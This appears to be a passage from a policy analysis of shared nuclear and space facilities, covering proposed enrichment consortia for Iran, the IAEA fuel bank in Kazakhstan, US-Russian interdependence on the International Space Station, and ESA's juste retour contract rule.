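Iran has often said that it would share an enrichment plant, provided the plant was in Iran. In September 2005, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad offered foreign companies and governments a partnership in Iranian enrichment. Western governments were not interested because Iranians would still have run the plant. In 2007, Saudi Arabia's foreign minister suggested a plant for the whole Middle East in a neutral country such as Switzerland, but Iran did not give up its own plants in exchange.

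The idea returned when Iran and the United States began talks in April 2025, with Oman as mediator. Press reports in May described an Iranian proposal to bring in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as shareholders and funders. Iran would keep enriching uranium in its existing plants, and its partners would see more of the programme. Some versions also gave the partners access to Iranian technology. That would have reassured them about Iran, but it would also have given two more states the ability to enrich.

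The American proposal, which Oman delivered at the end of May, also called for a consortium, but with a different arrangement. According to press reports, a regional consortium would manage new enrichment facilities and supply its members, including Iran. Iran could enrich to a low level at home until the consortium was working, and would then have to stop. The proposal left the location open. Negotiators discussed an island in the Gulf, while Iranian officials insisted on Iranian territory. Nobody settled who would supply or operate the centrifuges. President Trump then complicated the negotiations by declaring in early June that he would allow no enrichment at all.

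Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, rejected the proposal on 4 June. He argued that even a hundred nuclear power stations would be useless to Iran without enrichment, because the country would have to ask the United States for fuel. Nine days later Israel attacked Iran, and on 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

Talks resumed in February 2026 on narrower terms. Iranian officials suggested they might pause enrichment for up to three years and send their highly enriched uranium abroad, possibly to Russia, according to Mail.ru's *Сделка под авианосцами* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. War broke out again on 28 February.

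Neither of two later Iranian plans, as reported, includes a consortium. The first, a draft that Pakistan passed on during a ceasefire, offered to freeze enrichment for up to fifteen years and then enrich to 3.6 per cent, but ruled out dismantling Iran's nuclear facilities (i24NEWS's *Iran presents US 3-step plan to move from ceasefire*). The second, from September, offered to dilute Iran's 60 per cent uranium and transfer it to a third party, but only after a first stage that dealt with the fighting, the blockade and the Strait of Hormuz (The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026)). It isn't clear that the whole leadership agreed to this, since Iran's security chief has insisted that the uranium will stay in the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

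The war removed much of what Iran could have contributed to a shared enrichment plant. American bombs had badly damaged its main plants, the most obvious contribution, and Iranian drones had struck the Emirates, one of the partners Iran had wanted in 2025. The fifteen-year draft points away from a shared plant, because Iran would go back to enriching for itself when the freeze ended. A long freeze could in theory still give governments time to build a shared plant elsewhere, and Iran would have less to close than before.

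### Which explanation fits best?

People usually give four reasons why most of these plans were never built. States did not trust the host, the market already supplied fuel, countries without enrichment resented being put in a separate class from those with it, and governments did not want to give up the option of enriching uranium themselves. Comparing the plans helps to separate these reasons, because they placed different requirements on their members.

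| Plan | Did members have to give up enriching alone? | Who would hold the technology? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch, 1946 | Yes | The international Authority | Soviet rejection |
| Urenco, 1970 | Only commercially, with exceptions | All three members | Plants in each country |
| Eurodif, 1973 | No | France | One plant in France |
| German plan, 2006 | No | The centrifuge supplier | No host |
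| Angarsk, 2007 | No, but it was aimed at states without plants | Russia | Shares in a company, no new plant |
| American proposal to Iran, 2025 | Yes, after a transition | Undecided | Iranian rejection, then war |

Unwillingness to give up the option of a national programme best explains the two failures that mattered most for the spread of weapons. The Soviet Union in 1946 and Iran in 2025 already had programmes, and both rejected plans that would have ended them. The members of Urenco, which was built, kept their technology, and Britain kept its bomb. The pattern rests on very few cases, and governments seldom state their real motives, but Gromyko's later account and Khamenei's speech both fit it.

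The German plan did not require anyone to renounce anything, so a demand for renunciation cannot explain why it failed. The market is a better explanation. At an illustrative price of $100 per SWU, the 120,000 SWU that a large reactor needs each year would cost $12 million, while its electricity might sell for $400 million. Even a joint plant that halved the price of enrichment would save its members less than 2 per cent of their revenue. They might still pay for protection against a cut-off, but other suppliers or a stock of fuel would provide it more cheaply. The IAEA's experts similarly judged that the economic incentives for earlier plans had seldom been strong enough. They also mentioned national pride and worries about supply.

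Mistrust of the host matters most when a member would have no other source of enriched uranium. Belgium, Italy and Spain accepted a French plant run with French technology, and they could have bought elsewhere if France had failed to supply them. Iran would have had to close its own plants and rely on a shared one while under American sanctions. Its mistrust made keeping its own plants more valuable, so the two explanations are hard to separate in its case.

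Resentment of the division between countries with enrichment technology and those without has the weakest support as a separate cause. It did make supply guarantees harder to negotiate. But Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine accepted Russian terms that gave them no access to the technology, and the countries that complained most about the division never built a consortium of their own.

A plan's timing may therefore matter as much as its terms. In 1974 Iran had no enrichment plant and was eager to buy a share in one in France. By 2025 it had worked on centrifuges for forty years and would no longer settle for a share in another country's plant.

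## What does the fuel bank in Kazakhstan guarantee?

The fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a stock of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA owns and will sell to a member state whose normal supply has failed. It holds enough to run one large reactor for about three years. To buy from it, a state must have a clean safeguards record and no other supplier left.

Governments accepted the bank although they had rejected most plans for shared enrichment plants. It was much cheaper than a plant, and the IAEA says it does not affect any member's right to develop its own fuel cycle.

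### The money and the stock

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, proposed the bank in 2006. It was meant to offer an alternative to countries that wanted to produce their own nuclear fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010). NTI promised $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments added $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates met that condition in 2009, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Fact Sheet*. The IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors approved the bank in December 2010.

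Donors gave $150 million, which should cover the bank for at least 20 years, according to The Times of Central Asia. The donations listed by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan add up to slightly more, about $157 million. Exchange rates may explain the difference, because the European Union pledged its share in euros. In Al Bayan's list, the United States gave $49.5 million, almost as much as NTI, and Kazakhstan gave $400,000.

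The bank holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 4.95 per cent, in 60 cylinders. That is one full load for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, according to the newspaper Kazakhstanskaya Pravda. The IAEA says it is enough to power a large city for three years. Reactors replace only part of their fuel at a time, so a country with ten reactors could refuel two or three of them from the bank.

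The uranium arrived in two deliveries at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The French company Orano supplied the first 32 cylinders in October 2019. They travelled for about four weeks, by lorry to a French port, by ship to Russia and then by train (World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*). Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's national uranium company, supplied the rest on 10 December.

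The cylinders need to be recertified periodically so that the IAEA can ship the uranium abroad. Recertification used to require removing each cylinder, emptying it, testing it with pressurized water and refilling it. Inspectors instead tested 24 cylinders on site with ultrasound in 2023 and the other 36 in 2024. In January 2026, Kazakhstanskaya Pravda still reported a stock of 60 cylinders and 90 tonnes.

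### Making a withdrawal

A state applies to the IAEA, which sets five conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- The IAEA concluded in its latest safeguards report that the state had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
- The Board is not considering any safeguards problem in that state.
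- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will also cover the uranium from the bank.

The fuel bank most clearly applies when a government cuts off a customer for political reasons. A war that closes a transport route should also count, because a qualifying disruption may affect either the availability of the uranium or its transfer. In 2015 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, spoke of an "unforeseen, non-commercial disruption" (IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*). A state that finds the market price too high, or has not paid its supplier, would therefore probably not qualify.

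To buy from the bank, a state must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of its nuclear material. This excludes India, Pakistan and Israel, which accept inspection only at particular sites, and the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. NTI points out that a buyer does not need an additional protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

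Iran has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but the IAEA Board has been dealing with problems in Iran's safeguards record for years. Iran therefore cannot currently get fuel from the bank, although it complains more loudly than any other country about being refused fuel, as France refused it in 1991.

The IAEA's Director General decides whether a state meets the conditions for buying the uranium, and keeps the Board informed. The state then signs a supply agreement with the IAEA. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

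The buyer must pay the full cost of replacing the uranium it takes before the plant prepares the shipment. Under the 2010 plan, as Nuclear Engineering International described it, the buyer would have paid the market price at the time of delivery. If prices had risen before the IAEA bought replacements, the IAEA would have been short of money. The present rule seems to put that risk on the buyer. The IAEA would still have to find a seller, possibly in the same disrupted market, and until it did, the bank would have less uranium for the next applicant.

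Delivery could take about four months after the parties agree. The IAEA must give Kazakhstan at least 90 days' notice of what it plans to export, and shipping may take another month. Most reactors go a year or more between refuellings, so a government that applied early could probably wait that long.

The shipment contains uranium hexafluoride, not finished fuel. A factory still has to convert it to a powder, press it into pellets and build them into assemblies that fit the buyer's reactor. Only a few companies make assemblies for any given type of reactor. If one of them refuses to deliver, uranium from the bank does not replace the missing assemblies.

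### Deciding without a vote

If the Board had to vote on each request, countries could still lose their fuel supply over political disputes, which is the danger the bank was meant to reduce. A supplier that had cut off a country in a trade dispute could campaign with its allies against a replacement, and the country might not know the outcome until its reactor needed fuel. Because the conditions are fixed in advance, a government can check whether it would qualify before it orders a reactor.

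The Board first accepted this principle for a Russian reserve in November 2009. Its resolution lets the Director General supply eligible states without "case-by-case" authorisation (Horner, *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*). Eight members voted against the resolution and three abstained. A year later the Board approved the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and Pakistan absent (Horner, *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*).

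The conditions still leave much to the Director General's judgment. If a country's only remaining offer is at three times the usual price, or in return for a military base, the Director General has to decide whether that country is "unable" to get uranium. The conditions also contain no rule for choosing between two qualified applicants if the stock isn't enough for both.

The Board could still influence a decision. A member that wanted to stop a sale could raise a safeguards question about the buyer, and the buyer might not qualify while the Board was considering the question. The Director General also depends on the Board for reappointment and would find it hard to ignore strong opposition from its members.

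A state that the Director General turns down has little recourse. It has no contract with the IAEA until it signs a supply agreement, and it is not a party to the IAEA's agreement with Kazakhstan.

### The agreement with Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan offered in 2011 to host the bank and signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015. The text is in the IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017). The IAEA owns the uranium and pays to buy and move it. Kazakhstan provides the building, electricity, heating and local staff, for which the IAEA pays one euro a year.

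The uranium has much the same legal protection as CERN's property, including protection from seizure by legislation. Kazakh officials and the staff of the Ulba plant need the IAEA Director General's consent to enter the bank, except for safety and security inspections, the plant's contracted work and emergencies. The plant must record these visits and report them to the IAEA. The agreement has no general exception for national security like the one in CERN's agreement with Switzerland, although a government could try to interpret the emergency clause broadly.

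Kazakhstan guards the site, and the IAEA has no force of its own there. The IAEA may fit locks and seals and install equipment to check that nobody has removed, damaged or seized the uranium. This equipment would alert the IAEA to a seizure but would not prevent one.

The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017. It lasts ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives at least a year's notice. Neither side is known to have given notice by the January 2026 deadline, so the agreement should continue until 2037.

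In May 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that Kazakhstan was open to storing Iran's highly enriched uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal (Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026)). The fuel bank could not hold this uranium under the present agreement, which covers only the IAEA's own material enriched to at most 4.95 per cent and forbids any other use of the storage building.

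### If Kazakhstan or a neighbour refused

Kazakhstan has promised not to obstruct the movement of the IAEA's property. If it held back a shipment anyway, neither of the IAEA's remedies would get fuel to the buyer in time. The IAEA could go to arbitration, but Kazakhstan could take six months to appoint its arbitrator before the President of the International Court of Justice stepped in. The IAEA could also end the agreement for a serious breach on a year's notice, and Kazakhstan would then have to pay for moving the bank abroad.

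Kazakhstan would gain little from keeping the uranium. The stock contains about three tonnes of uranium-235, in principle enough for roughly a hundred bombs after further enrichment, but Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant. It also has no working power station that could use the fuel, though it is preparing to build one. As the world's largest uranium producer, it needs customers to trust its deliveries. If Kazakhstan refused to release the uranium, pressure from a powerful neighbour seems a likelier reason than a wish to keep it.

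Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the IAEA also needed permission to ship uranium through other countries. It signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015 and, according to Al Bayan, one with China in April 2017. With two routes, neither country can block the bank's shipments alone. This matters most with Russia, which has the largest enrichment industry in the world. If Russia cut off a customer, it might not want to let replacement uranium cross its territory, and the shipment would have to go through China.

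If both refused, the IAEA could try to send the cylinders across the Caspian Sea, which would require new permissions. It could also arrange a swap, in which a supplier elsewhere delivers uranium to the buyer and takes ownership of the same amount in Oskemen. Kazakhstan would have to agree, because the IAEA may not sell its property inside the country without consent. The IAEA might also struggle to find a supplier for the swap, because a state qualifies for the bank only if nobody will sell to it.

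### The reserve at Angarsk

Russia keeps a larger reserve, of 120 tonnes, at Angarsk. Harvey stresses in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* that it is separate from the jointly owned enrichment centre there. Russia had filled the reserve by December 2010, nine years before the IAEA's bank received any uranium.

Here too, a state that has lost its supply applies to the IAEA, and the Director General decides whether it qualifies. Russia then supplies the uranium to the IAEA, which passes it on to the state. The state pays the market price, and the money goes towards refilling the reserve. The IAEA valued the stock at about $250 million. Russia paid for all of it and also pays for storage and security.

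Russia could set up its reserve at Angarsk quickly because it did not need donors, a host country or a transit agreement. But a single government therefore has physical control of the uranium until it leaves Russian territory. World Nuclear News' *Go-ahead for nuclear fuel reserve* said in 2009 that it was unclear how the reserve would work in difficult political circumstances. A country that Russia had cut off would be unwise to rely on it. For a country in dispute with Western suppliers, Angarsk might be safer than the bank in Kazakhstan, since Russia would have less reason to refuse.

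### Why has nobody used them?

There is no public record of a withdrawal from either reserve. The stock in Kazakhstan was the same size in January 2026 as in December 2019.

This could mean that the reserves work by deterring cut-offs. A supplier gains less by cutting off a customer that can buy uranium elsewhere, so a reserve might never have to sell any. It could also mean that few countries want the service, since they can change suppliers or keep their own stocks. The World Nuclear Association has argued that supply guarantees should work through existing suppliers.

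The second explanation fits the evidence better. After 2022, several other countries with Russian-designed reactors joined Ukraine in turning to commercial suppliers to replace Russian fuel. They had alternatives, so they would not have qualified for the bank, and most of them needed finished assemblies anyway. The bank is also too small to deter much, since a supplier that wanted to pressure a country with a dozen reactors would only have to wait until the reserve ran out.

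The bank's effect on national enrichment is also hard to find. Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary, argues that the bank makes it harder for governments to justify an expensive enrichment plant, since they can get fuel without one. But no government is known to have given up enrichment because of the bank, and Iran began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021, after the bank had opened.

Some of the bank's success may be invisible, because a government that dropped a plan for enrichment, or a supplier that decided against making a threat, would have little reason to say so. Even a little success would justify the expense. Spread over 20 years, the donations come to about $7.5 million a year, and the IAEA still has the uranium.

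## How do space station partners depend on each other?

The International Space Station has no host state, and each partner owns only the modules it supplied, but the American and Russian modules can't operate without each other. The two countries kept the station running after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although much of their other cooperation in space ended.

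### The 1998 agreement

Fifteen governments signed the station's founding agreement on 29 January 1998. The eleven European governments act as a single partner, alongside the United States, Russia, Japan and Canada. The English text is in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998).

*Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) explains that the negotiators chose to have each partner register its own modules instead of treating the station as a single object. A partner has jurisdiction over the modules it registers, and over its own nationals anywhere on board. For patent law, an invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan. If an astronaut injures a colleague from another country, the astronaut's government has the first claim to prosecute. The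 colleague's government can take over if, within 90 days of consultations, the astronaut's government agrees or gives no assurance that it will pursue the case.

A partner cannot transfer a module to an outsider without the others' consent. Each partner decides whether a proposed use of its own module is peaceful, but may not use that power to deny another partner shared resources such as electricity.

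The agreement gives the United States the lead in overall management, engineering and safety rules, with consensus as the goal. NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) lets NASA, which chairs the board that coordinates operations, decide if the partners can't agree in time. This gives NASA the final decision on most technical questions. But a partner that objects can ask for consultations and meanwhile refuse to carry out the decision on its own modules, so NASA cannot make Russia fire an engine. Political disputes go only to consultation, so the chair cannot decide them. Arbitration requires the agreement of the partners concerned.

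Any state may withdraw on a year's notice, and the partners must then try to agree on terms. Only Canada must leave its equipment in working order for the others. It must give the United States the drawings, software and spare parts for its robotic arm, in return for compensation. The reason stated in the agreement is that Canada's contribution is essential. Russia has no such duty, although its engines are at least as essential.

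### Who supplies what

The station flies at about 415 kilometres, where thin air slows it. Without regular engine firings to raise its orbit (reboosts), it would fall to Earth in roughly one to two years, according to NASA's *International Space Station Deorbit Analysis Summary* (2024). Russian engines have done most of the reboosts, using fuel that Progress cargo craft deliver.

Four American gyroscopes, which are heavy spinning wheels, normally hold the station's orientation by absorbing small disturbances. When they can't absorb any more, Russian thrusters take over. The thrusters also control the station during dockings. The Space Review describes an incident in which a wrong command from the ground overloaded the gyroscopes, and the Russian thrusters had to hold the station steady for more than five hours.

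Russia in turn depends on American solar arrays, which produce most of the station's power and supply some of it to the Russian segment. American satellites also relay much of the data between the station and the ground.

Canada supplied the main robotic arm, which moves equipment around the outside of the station and catches some arriving cargo craft. Astronauts on the station and ground controllers in Houston and near Montreal operate it. Europe and Japan contributed laboratories and, at various times, cargo craft.

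Ground control is also divided, with Houston and Moscow each commanding only their own segment. Futurism reported in 2022, citing a NASA document, that only American astronauts have the training to deal fully with failures in the American segment. The same applies to Russian cosmonauts and the Russian segment, so at least one American and one Russian must be on board at all times.

### Did anyone plan this?

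The division of work mostly followed from what each country already had. The United States had spent years designing a station called Freedom with European, Japanese and Canadian partners, and Russia had plans and hardware for a successor to its Mir station. Russian modules came with engines, while the American design had large solar arrays.

Both governments had reasons to combine the projects. In June 1993 the US House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling Freedom, and NASA expected Russian participation to save about $2 billion. American officials also wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers employed at home so they wouldn't sell their skills to countries such as Iran. That year Russia also agreed to limit a sale of rocket technology to India that Washington had opposed. The Moscow Times (2015) stresses a more political motive: leaders on both sides saw their space programmes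 as tools of reconciliation.

None of these motives required the two segments to be inseparable, and the planners seem to have tried to limit the dependence. Members of Congress wanted Russia's contribution to improve the station without becoming indispensable. Under the 1998 memorandum, Russia was to add a platform supplying an average of 19 kilowatts, after which the Russian segment would use American electricity only as a reserve for essential systems. Russia never launched the platform, so its segment's reliance on American electricity, which was meant to be temporary, became permanent.

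NASA also tried to protect itself against Russian delays. The memorandum scheduled Russia's first main module, which had living quarters and engines, for December 1998, but it arrived in July 2000. NASA had meanwhile paid for a standby propulsion module, which it shelved once the Russian one was working. NASA also paid for and owns the station's first module, Zarya, but a Russian company built it, and Russia launched and operates it.

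Cost and convenience therefore explain the dependence better than any plan to restrain either government. The choice of orbit was a partial exception, because the partners picked one that Russian rockets could reach from Kazakhstan, although American rockets could have carried more to an orbit nearer the equator.

### The crises of 2014 and 2022

In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. The United States had retired its space shuttle in 2011, so its astronauts could reach orbit only on Russian Soyuz craft, at roughly $70 million a seat. Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister under American sanctions, suggested that the astronauts use a trampoline instead. The United States wanted to keep the station going beyond 2020, but in May Rogozin said that Russia would not, and that it would stop selling rocket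 engines for American military launches.

Russia carried out neither threat. It kept flying Americans and delivering engines, and in 2015 it agreed to stay until 2024. The threat to the station was also cautious, because it would not have taken effect for six years and did not cover the paid flights.

Rogozin headed Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, by the time of the 2022 invasion. He asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. He also shared a video in which the Russian segment detached and left the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei behind. NASA replied that the partners had not designed the station to be separated and that neither segment could work independently. Vande Hei flew home on a Soyuz in March, as planned.

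Much other space cooperation with Russia did end. Russia stopped selling rocket engines to American companies and withdrew its launch crews from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana. It also refused to launch satellites for OneWeb, a company partly owned by the British government. The European Space Agency suspended a joint Mars mission, and Russia ended joint experiments with Germany on the station itself.

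NASA and Roscosmos kept exchanging fuel, power and crews. In July 2022 Russian cosmonauts posed on board with the flags of two occupied Ukrainian regions. NASA rebuked them publicly, but it had no authority over Russian nationals. Rogozin lost his job that month, and the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment. Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, soon announced that Russia would leave after 2024, but in 2023 the Russian government approved operations until 2028.

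Dependence seems to have affected which forms of cooperation stopped and which continued. American companies already had stocks of Russian engines and were developing replacements, whereas nobody had a replacement for the station's Russian segment. The Mars mission fits this explanation less well, because Europe needed a Russian rocket and lander for its rover and gave them up anyway, which delayed the mission by years. But Europe could store the rover safely on the ground, while ending cooperation on the station would have put both countries' crews at risk within months.

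### Building substitutes

The United States and Russia have since tried to depend less on each other, and the United States has made more progress. In 2020 SpaceX's Crew Dragon began carrying astronauts, which ended NASA's need to buy Soyuz seats. The two countries later began swapping seats, with an American on each Soyuz and a Russian on each Dragon, so that both segments still have trained crew if an accident grounds either craft.

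Substitutes for Russian propulsion came more slowly. In March 2022 NASA said the American cargo craft Cygnus, which had been tested for raising the station's orbit, could not replace the Russian system. Cygnus raised the orbit that June, and a cargo version of Dragon did so in November 2024. Another Dragon arrived in August 2025 with extra engines and fuel to raise the orbit repeatedly over several months. The extra capacity soon helped Russia too, because an accident that November damaged its only working launch pad for crews at Baikonur and interrupted its flights.

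| Task | Main supplier | Alternative in 2014 | Alternative in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the orbit | Russia | A European cargo craft, on its last flight | Dragon and Cygnus, for part of the work |
| Control during dockings | Russia | No full substitute | No full substitute |
| Most of the power | United States | No full substitute | No full substitute |
| Carrying crews | Russia in 2014, both countries in 2026 | None | Each can carry the other's crews |
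| Main robotic arm | Canada | None | None |

The plan for disposing of the station also changed. The station is so large that an uncontrolled fall would endanger people on the ground, so its operators have to steer it into a remote part of the ocean. A NASA report from January 2022, quoted in Pearlman's *U.S.-developed deorbit capability for ISS* (2023), found that three Russian Progress craft could do this. After Russia invaded Ukraine, NASA decided to buy an American craft instead, which it estimates will cost $1.5 billion in total (SpacePolicyOnline.com, *NASA: ISS Deorbit Vehicle Will Cost $1.5 Billion*).

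NASA's stated reason is that Progress craft do not leave enough margin to keep the risk to the public below the American limit of 1 in 10,000. That may be correct, but NASA had accepted Progress only three weeks before the invasion, so distrust of Russia probably played a part.

### The position in 2026

On 14 July 2026 the head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, announced that Russia would operate the station through 2030, the date the other partners had already accepted. SpacePolicyOnline.com's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* reports that NASA confirmed his account, including the continuation of seat swaps. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *俄副总理：俄正在与伙伴国讨论国际空间站延期运行至2032年的问题* (2026) that Russia's first deputy prime minister, Denis Manturov, said in October that the partners were discussing a further extension to 2032.

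Under the current deorbit plan, two Russian Progress craft and a new American vehicle will lower the station over about two years, starting in 2028, according to Sputnik's *俄“进步”号飞船和美国USDV航天器将共同引导国际空间站降轨* (2026). The other partners had broadly approved the plan by August, but NASA and Roscosmos still had to sign an agreement dividing responsibility. If the American vehicle fails, the backup is two Progress craft and the Russian segment's own engines, according to *U.S.-Russian ISS Commission*. An extension to 2032 would presumably delay the plan, and NASA says its vehicle could wait on the ground.

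The more immediate problem is air leaks in a tunnel at the end of the Russian segment. NASA told Congress in March that the leaks had stopped, but they returned. In June, five of the seven crew members sheltered in a Dragon while the other two prepared for extensive repairs. Roscosmos then decided to apply more sealant instead. The two agencies still disagree about how serious the leaks are. NASA sets the overall safety rules, but the tunnel is Russian, so everyone on board depends on a repair that Roscosmos chose.

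Neither the United States nor Russia has another station ready. Russia plans to launch the first module of its own station in 2028. NASA (2026) reported in March that it could not afford even one of the two commercial stations it had hoped to support, and warned of a gap in the American presence in orbit. The lack of a replacement probably explains the interest in extending the current station's life at least as well as goodwill does.

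### When does dependence restrain a partner?

The station's history suggests that dependence restrains a partner when the part it supplies is hard to replace, withdrawing it would hurt both sides, and neither side is close to having a substitute.

A part that is hard to replace gives its supplier leverage, but this alone does not deter the supplier from withholding it. A company that provides centrifuges as a black box, or advanced AI chips, can often afford to lose one customer. Russia had more to lose from cutting off the station, because without reboosts it would have lost its own modules along with everyone else's, as well as the only place in orbit where its cosmonauts could work.

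A partner has less to lose from a break when it has nearly finished replacing what the other supplies. The other partner knows this and has reason to start on a replacement of its own. In 2014 Russia had no station of its own and the United States had no crew vehicle. By 2026 the United States could carry its own crews and do some of the reboosting, yet cooperation continued. The substitutes are still incomplete, and a government may also want to keep a working partnership that it could just manage without. Whether cooperation depends on mutual need will be better tested if Russia's new station is operating before the International Space Station closes.

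The evidence comes from two crises between the same two powers. Both had citizens on board, and concern for the crews may have mattered as much as the hardware. The smaller partners also have less protection, because the station could keep flying without the European or Japanese laboratory. Neither Europe nor Japan could therefore threaten the others as Russia did.

Even between the two main partners, mutual dependence protected the station but not their wider relations. Russia relied on electricity from the American side of the station when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

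## How are members persuaded to pay?

Governments pay for shared facilities more willingly when the money comes back as work for their own industry. The European Space Agency (ESA) collects cash and promises each member contracts in proportion to its contribution. ITER, the fusion reactor in southern France, has its members build most of the machine, much as the space station's partners supplied their own modules. CERN mostly collects cash and buys from whoever makes a good offer. The choice of arrangement affects cost, speed and what an unhappy member can withhold.

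### How ESA shares out the work

Every ESA member must pay an amount based on its GDP towards the mandatory activities, mainly the science programme. These activities receive about 20 per cent of members' contributions, according to ESA. The other 80 per cent goes to optional programmes, and each government decides which to join and how much to pay.

Ministers last made these choices in November 2025, and ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) shows how much support varied between programmes. ESA asked for €3.77 billion for exploration and got €2.98 billion. It asked for €60 million for InCubed, a small programme that helps companies develop Earth observation products, and was offered €92.6 million. Spain paid the full €325 million for one Earth observation project.

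Juste retour is the rule that a member's industry receives contracts roughly in proportion to what the member pays. JAXA's *Annex V*, a copy of part of ESA's founding convention on the Japanese space agency's website, gives the formula:

return coefficient = share of the value of all contracts ÷ share of all contributions

ESA's Council weights the value of contracts by their technological interest, so a euro spent on engine design can count for more than a euro spent on routine work.

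For example, Britain promised €90 million, or 5 per cent, of the €1.8 billion that governments committed to an Earth observation programme called FutureEO. Suppose ESA places contracts with a weighted value of €1.6 billion, and British firms win €80 million of work counted at full value. That is also 5 per cent, so Britain's coefficient is 1. If €32 million of the British work were routine and counted at half its value, the British total would fall to €64 million, or 4 per cent, and the coefficient to 0.8.

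Under the convention, each member's overall coefficient should ideally be 1, and the Council cannot set the minimum below 0.8. ESA has since aimed higher, and its *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* gives 0.98 as an example of a target under a rule from 1997.

ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and reviews them formally every three years. If a member is below the minimum at a review, the Director General must propose ways to correct the shortfall within a year under the normal contract rules. If it persists, the Director General must propose measures that override those rules, so a member's claim to contracts can eventually outweigh ordinary competition. ESA also needs a member's agreement before it excludes one of that member's firms from a field for industrial policy reasons.

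ESA also calculates the return for each programme, and a surplus in one cannot offset a shortfall in another. Bidders must form teams whose nationalities roughly match the contributions, and ESA sometimes accepts bids only from firms in named countries. It audits companies, especially subsidiaries, to check where they do the work.

Under the convention's formula, members' returns cannot all be above 1 or all be below it, because their shares of contracts and their shares of contributions each add up to 100 per cent. This casts doubt on a figure in European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*, which puts the actual return at between 0.9 and 0.95 for all members over five years. The figure may be a minimum, or it may compare contracts with contributions before ESA deducts its own running costs.

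### Is the rule worth its cost?

The main criticism is that juste retour spreads work to weaker suppliers. A company building a satellite may know a good valve maker in Italy but have to use one in a country that is still owed work. Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024) reports that main contractors have often had to choose subcontractors from a specific country, and that people often blame this for delays. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended abolishing the rule.

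In *Building a European Competitive Edge in Space*, a report for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) argue that the rule keeps the industry fragmented. They report that Europe's share of the world market for building and launching spacecraft fell from 21 per cent in 2008 to 10 per cent in 2023. ESA takes an average of 33 weeks to process a contract, compared with 18 at NASA.

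These figures do not isolate the effect of juste retour. SpaceX's cheap reusable rockets took much of the launch market over the same period, and ESA's purchasing may be slow for other reasons. Critics also blame juste retour for the delays to the Ariane 6 rocket, the best-known example, but an older opinion piece in SpaceNews says ESA had exempted Ariane 6 from the rule so that industry could concentrate development in one joint venture.

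The usual defence is that many members would otherwise not pay. A commentary in The Space Review doubts that some governments would keep contributing if the benefits went to industries in more competitive countries. Spain became the fourth-largest contributor in 2025, and its science minister, Diana Morant, said it would work with ESA "to develop its own industry", according to ISS Tracker's *How Spain and Poland pushed Europes new priorities with record contributions*. The Norwegian government's *The European Space Agency* credits membership with helping Norway build expertise in strategically important technology. Such countries are paying partly to get work for their less experienced suppliers.

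The European Union has less need for such a rule because its members pay into a general budget regardless of who wins the contracts. It can therefore use competitive tenders for its own space programmes. ESA has to raise most of its money one programme at a time, and governments tend to support the programmes that suit their own firms. Italy, for instance, paid for 70 per cent of the Vega rocket and its companies won the largest contracts, according to FlightGlobal's *Calls made for flexibility and reduced political interference in space contracts*.

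But juste retour does not guarantee that governments will keep paying. European Spaceflight's *Germany, Italy, and the UK Slash ESA Contributions by €430M* reports that three of the largest contributors cut their payments in 2025. Poland quadrupled its payment that year, from €47.7 million to €193.4 million, but ISS Tracker links Poland's priorities to the geopolitical situation. The promise of contracts probably influences which programmes a government chooses more than how much it can afford.

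### Adjusting the payments instead

ESA has tried to keep the link between payments and contracts while giving companies more freedom. In December 2024 a working group of governments, companies and ESA staff recommended simpler calculations and broader programmes, with fewer separate balances to meet. Josef Aschbacher, ESA's Director General, ruled out dropping the link.

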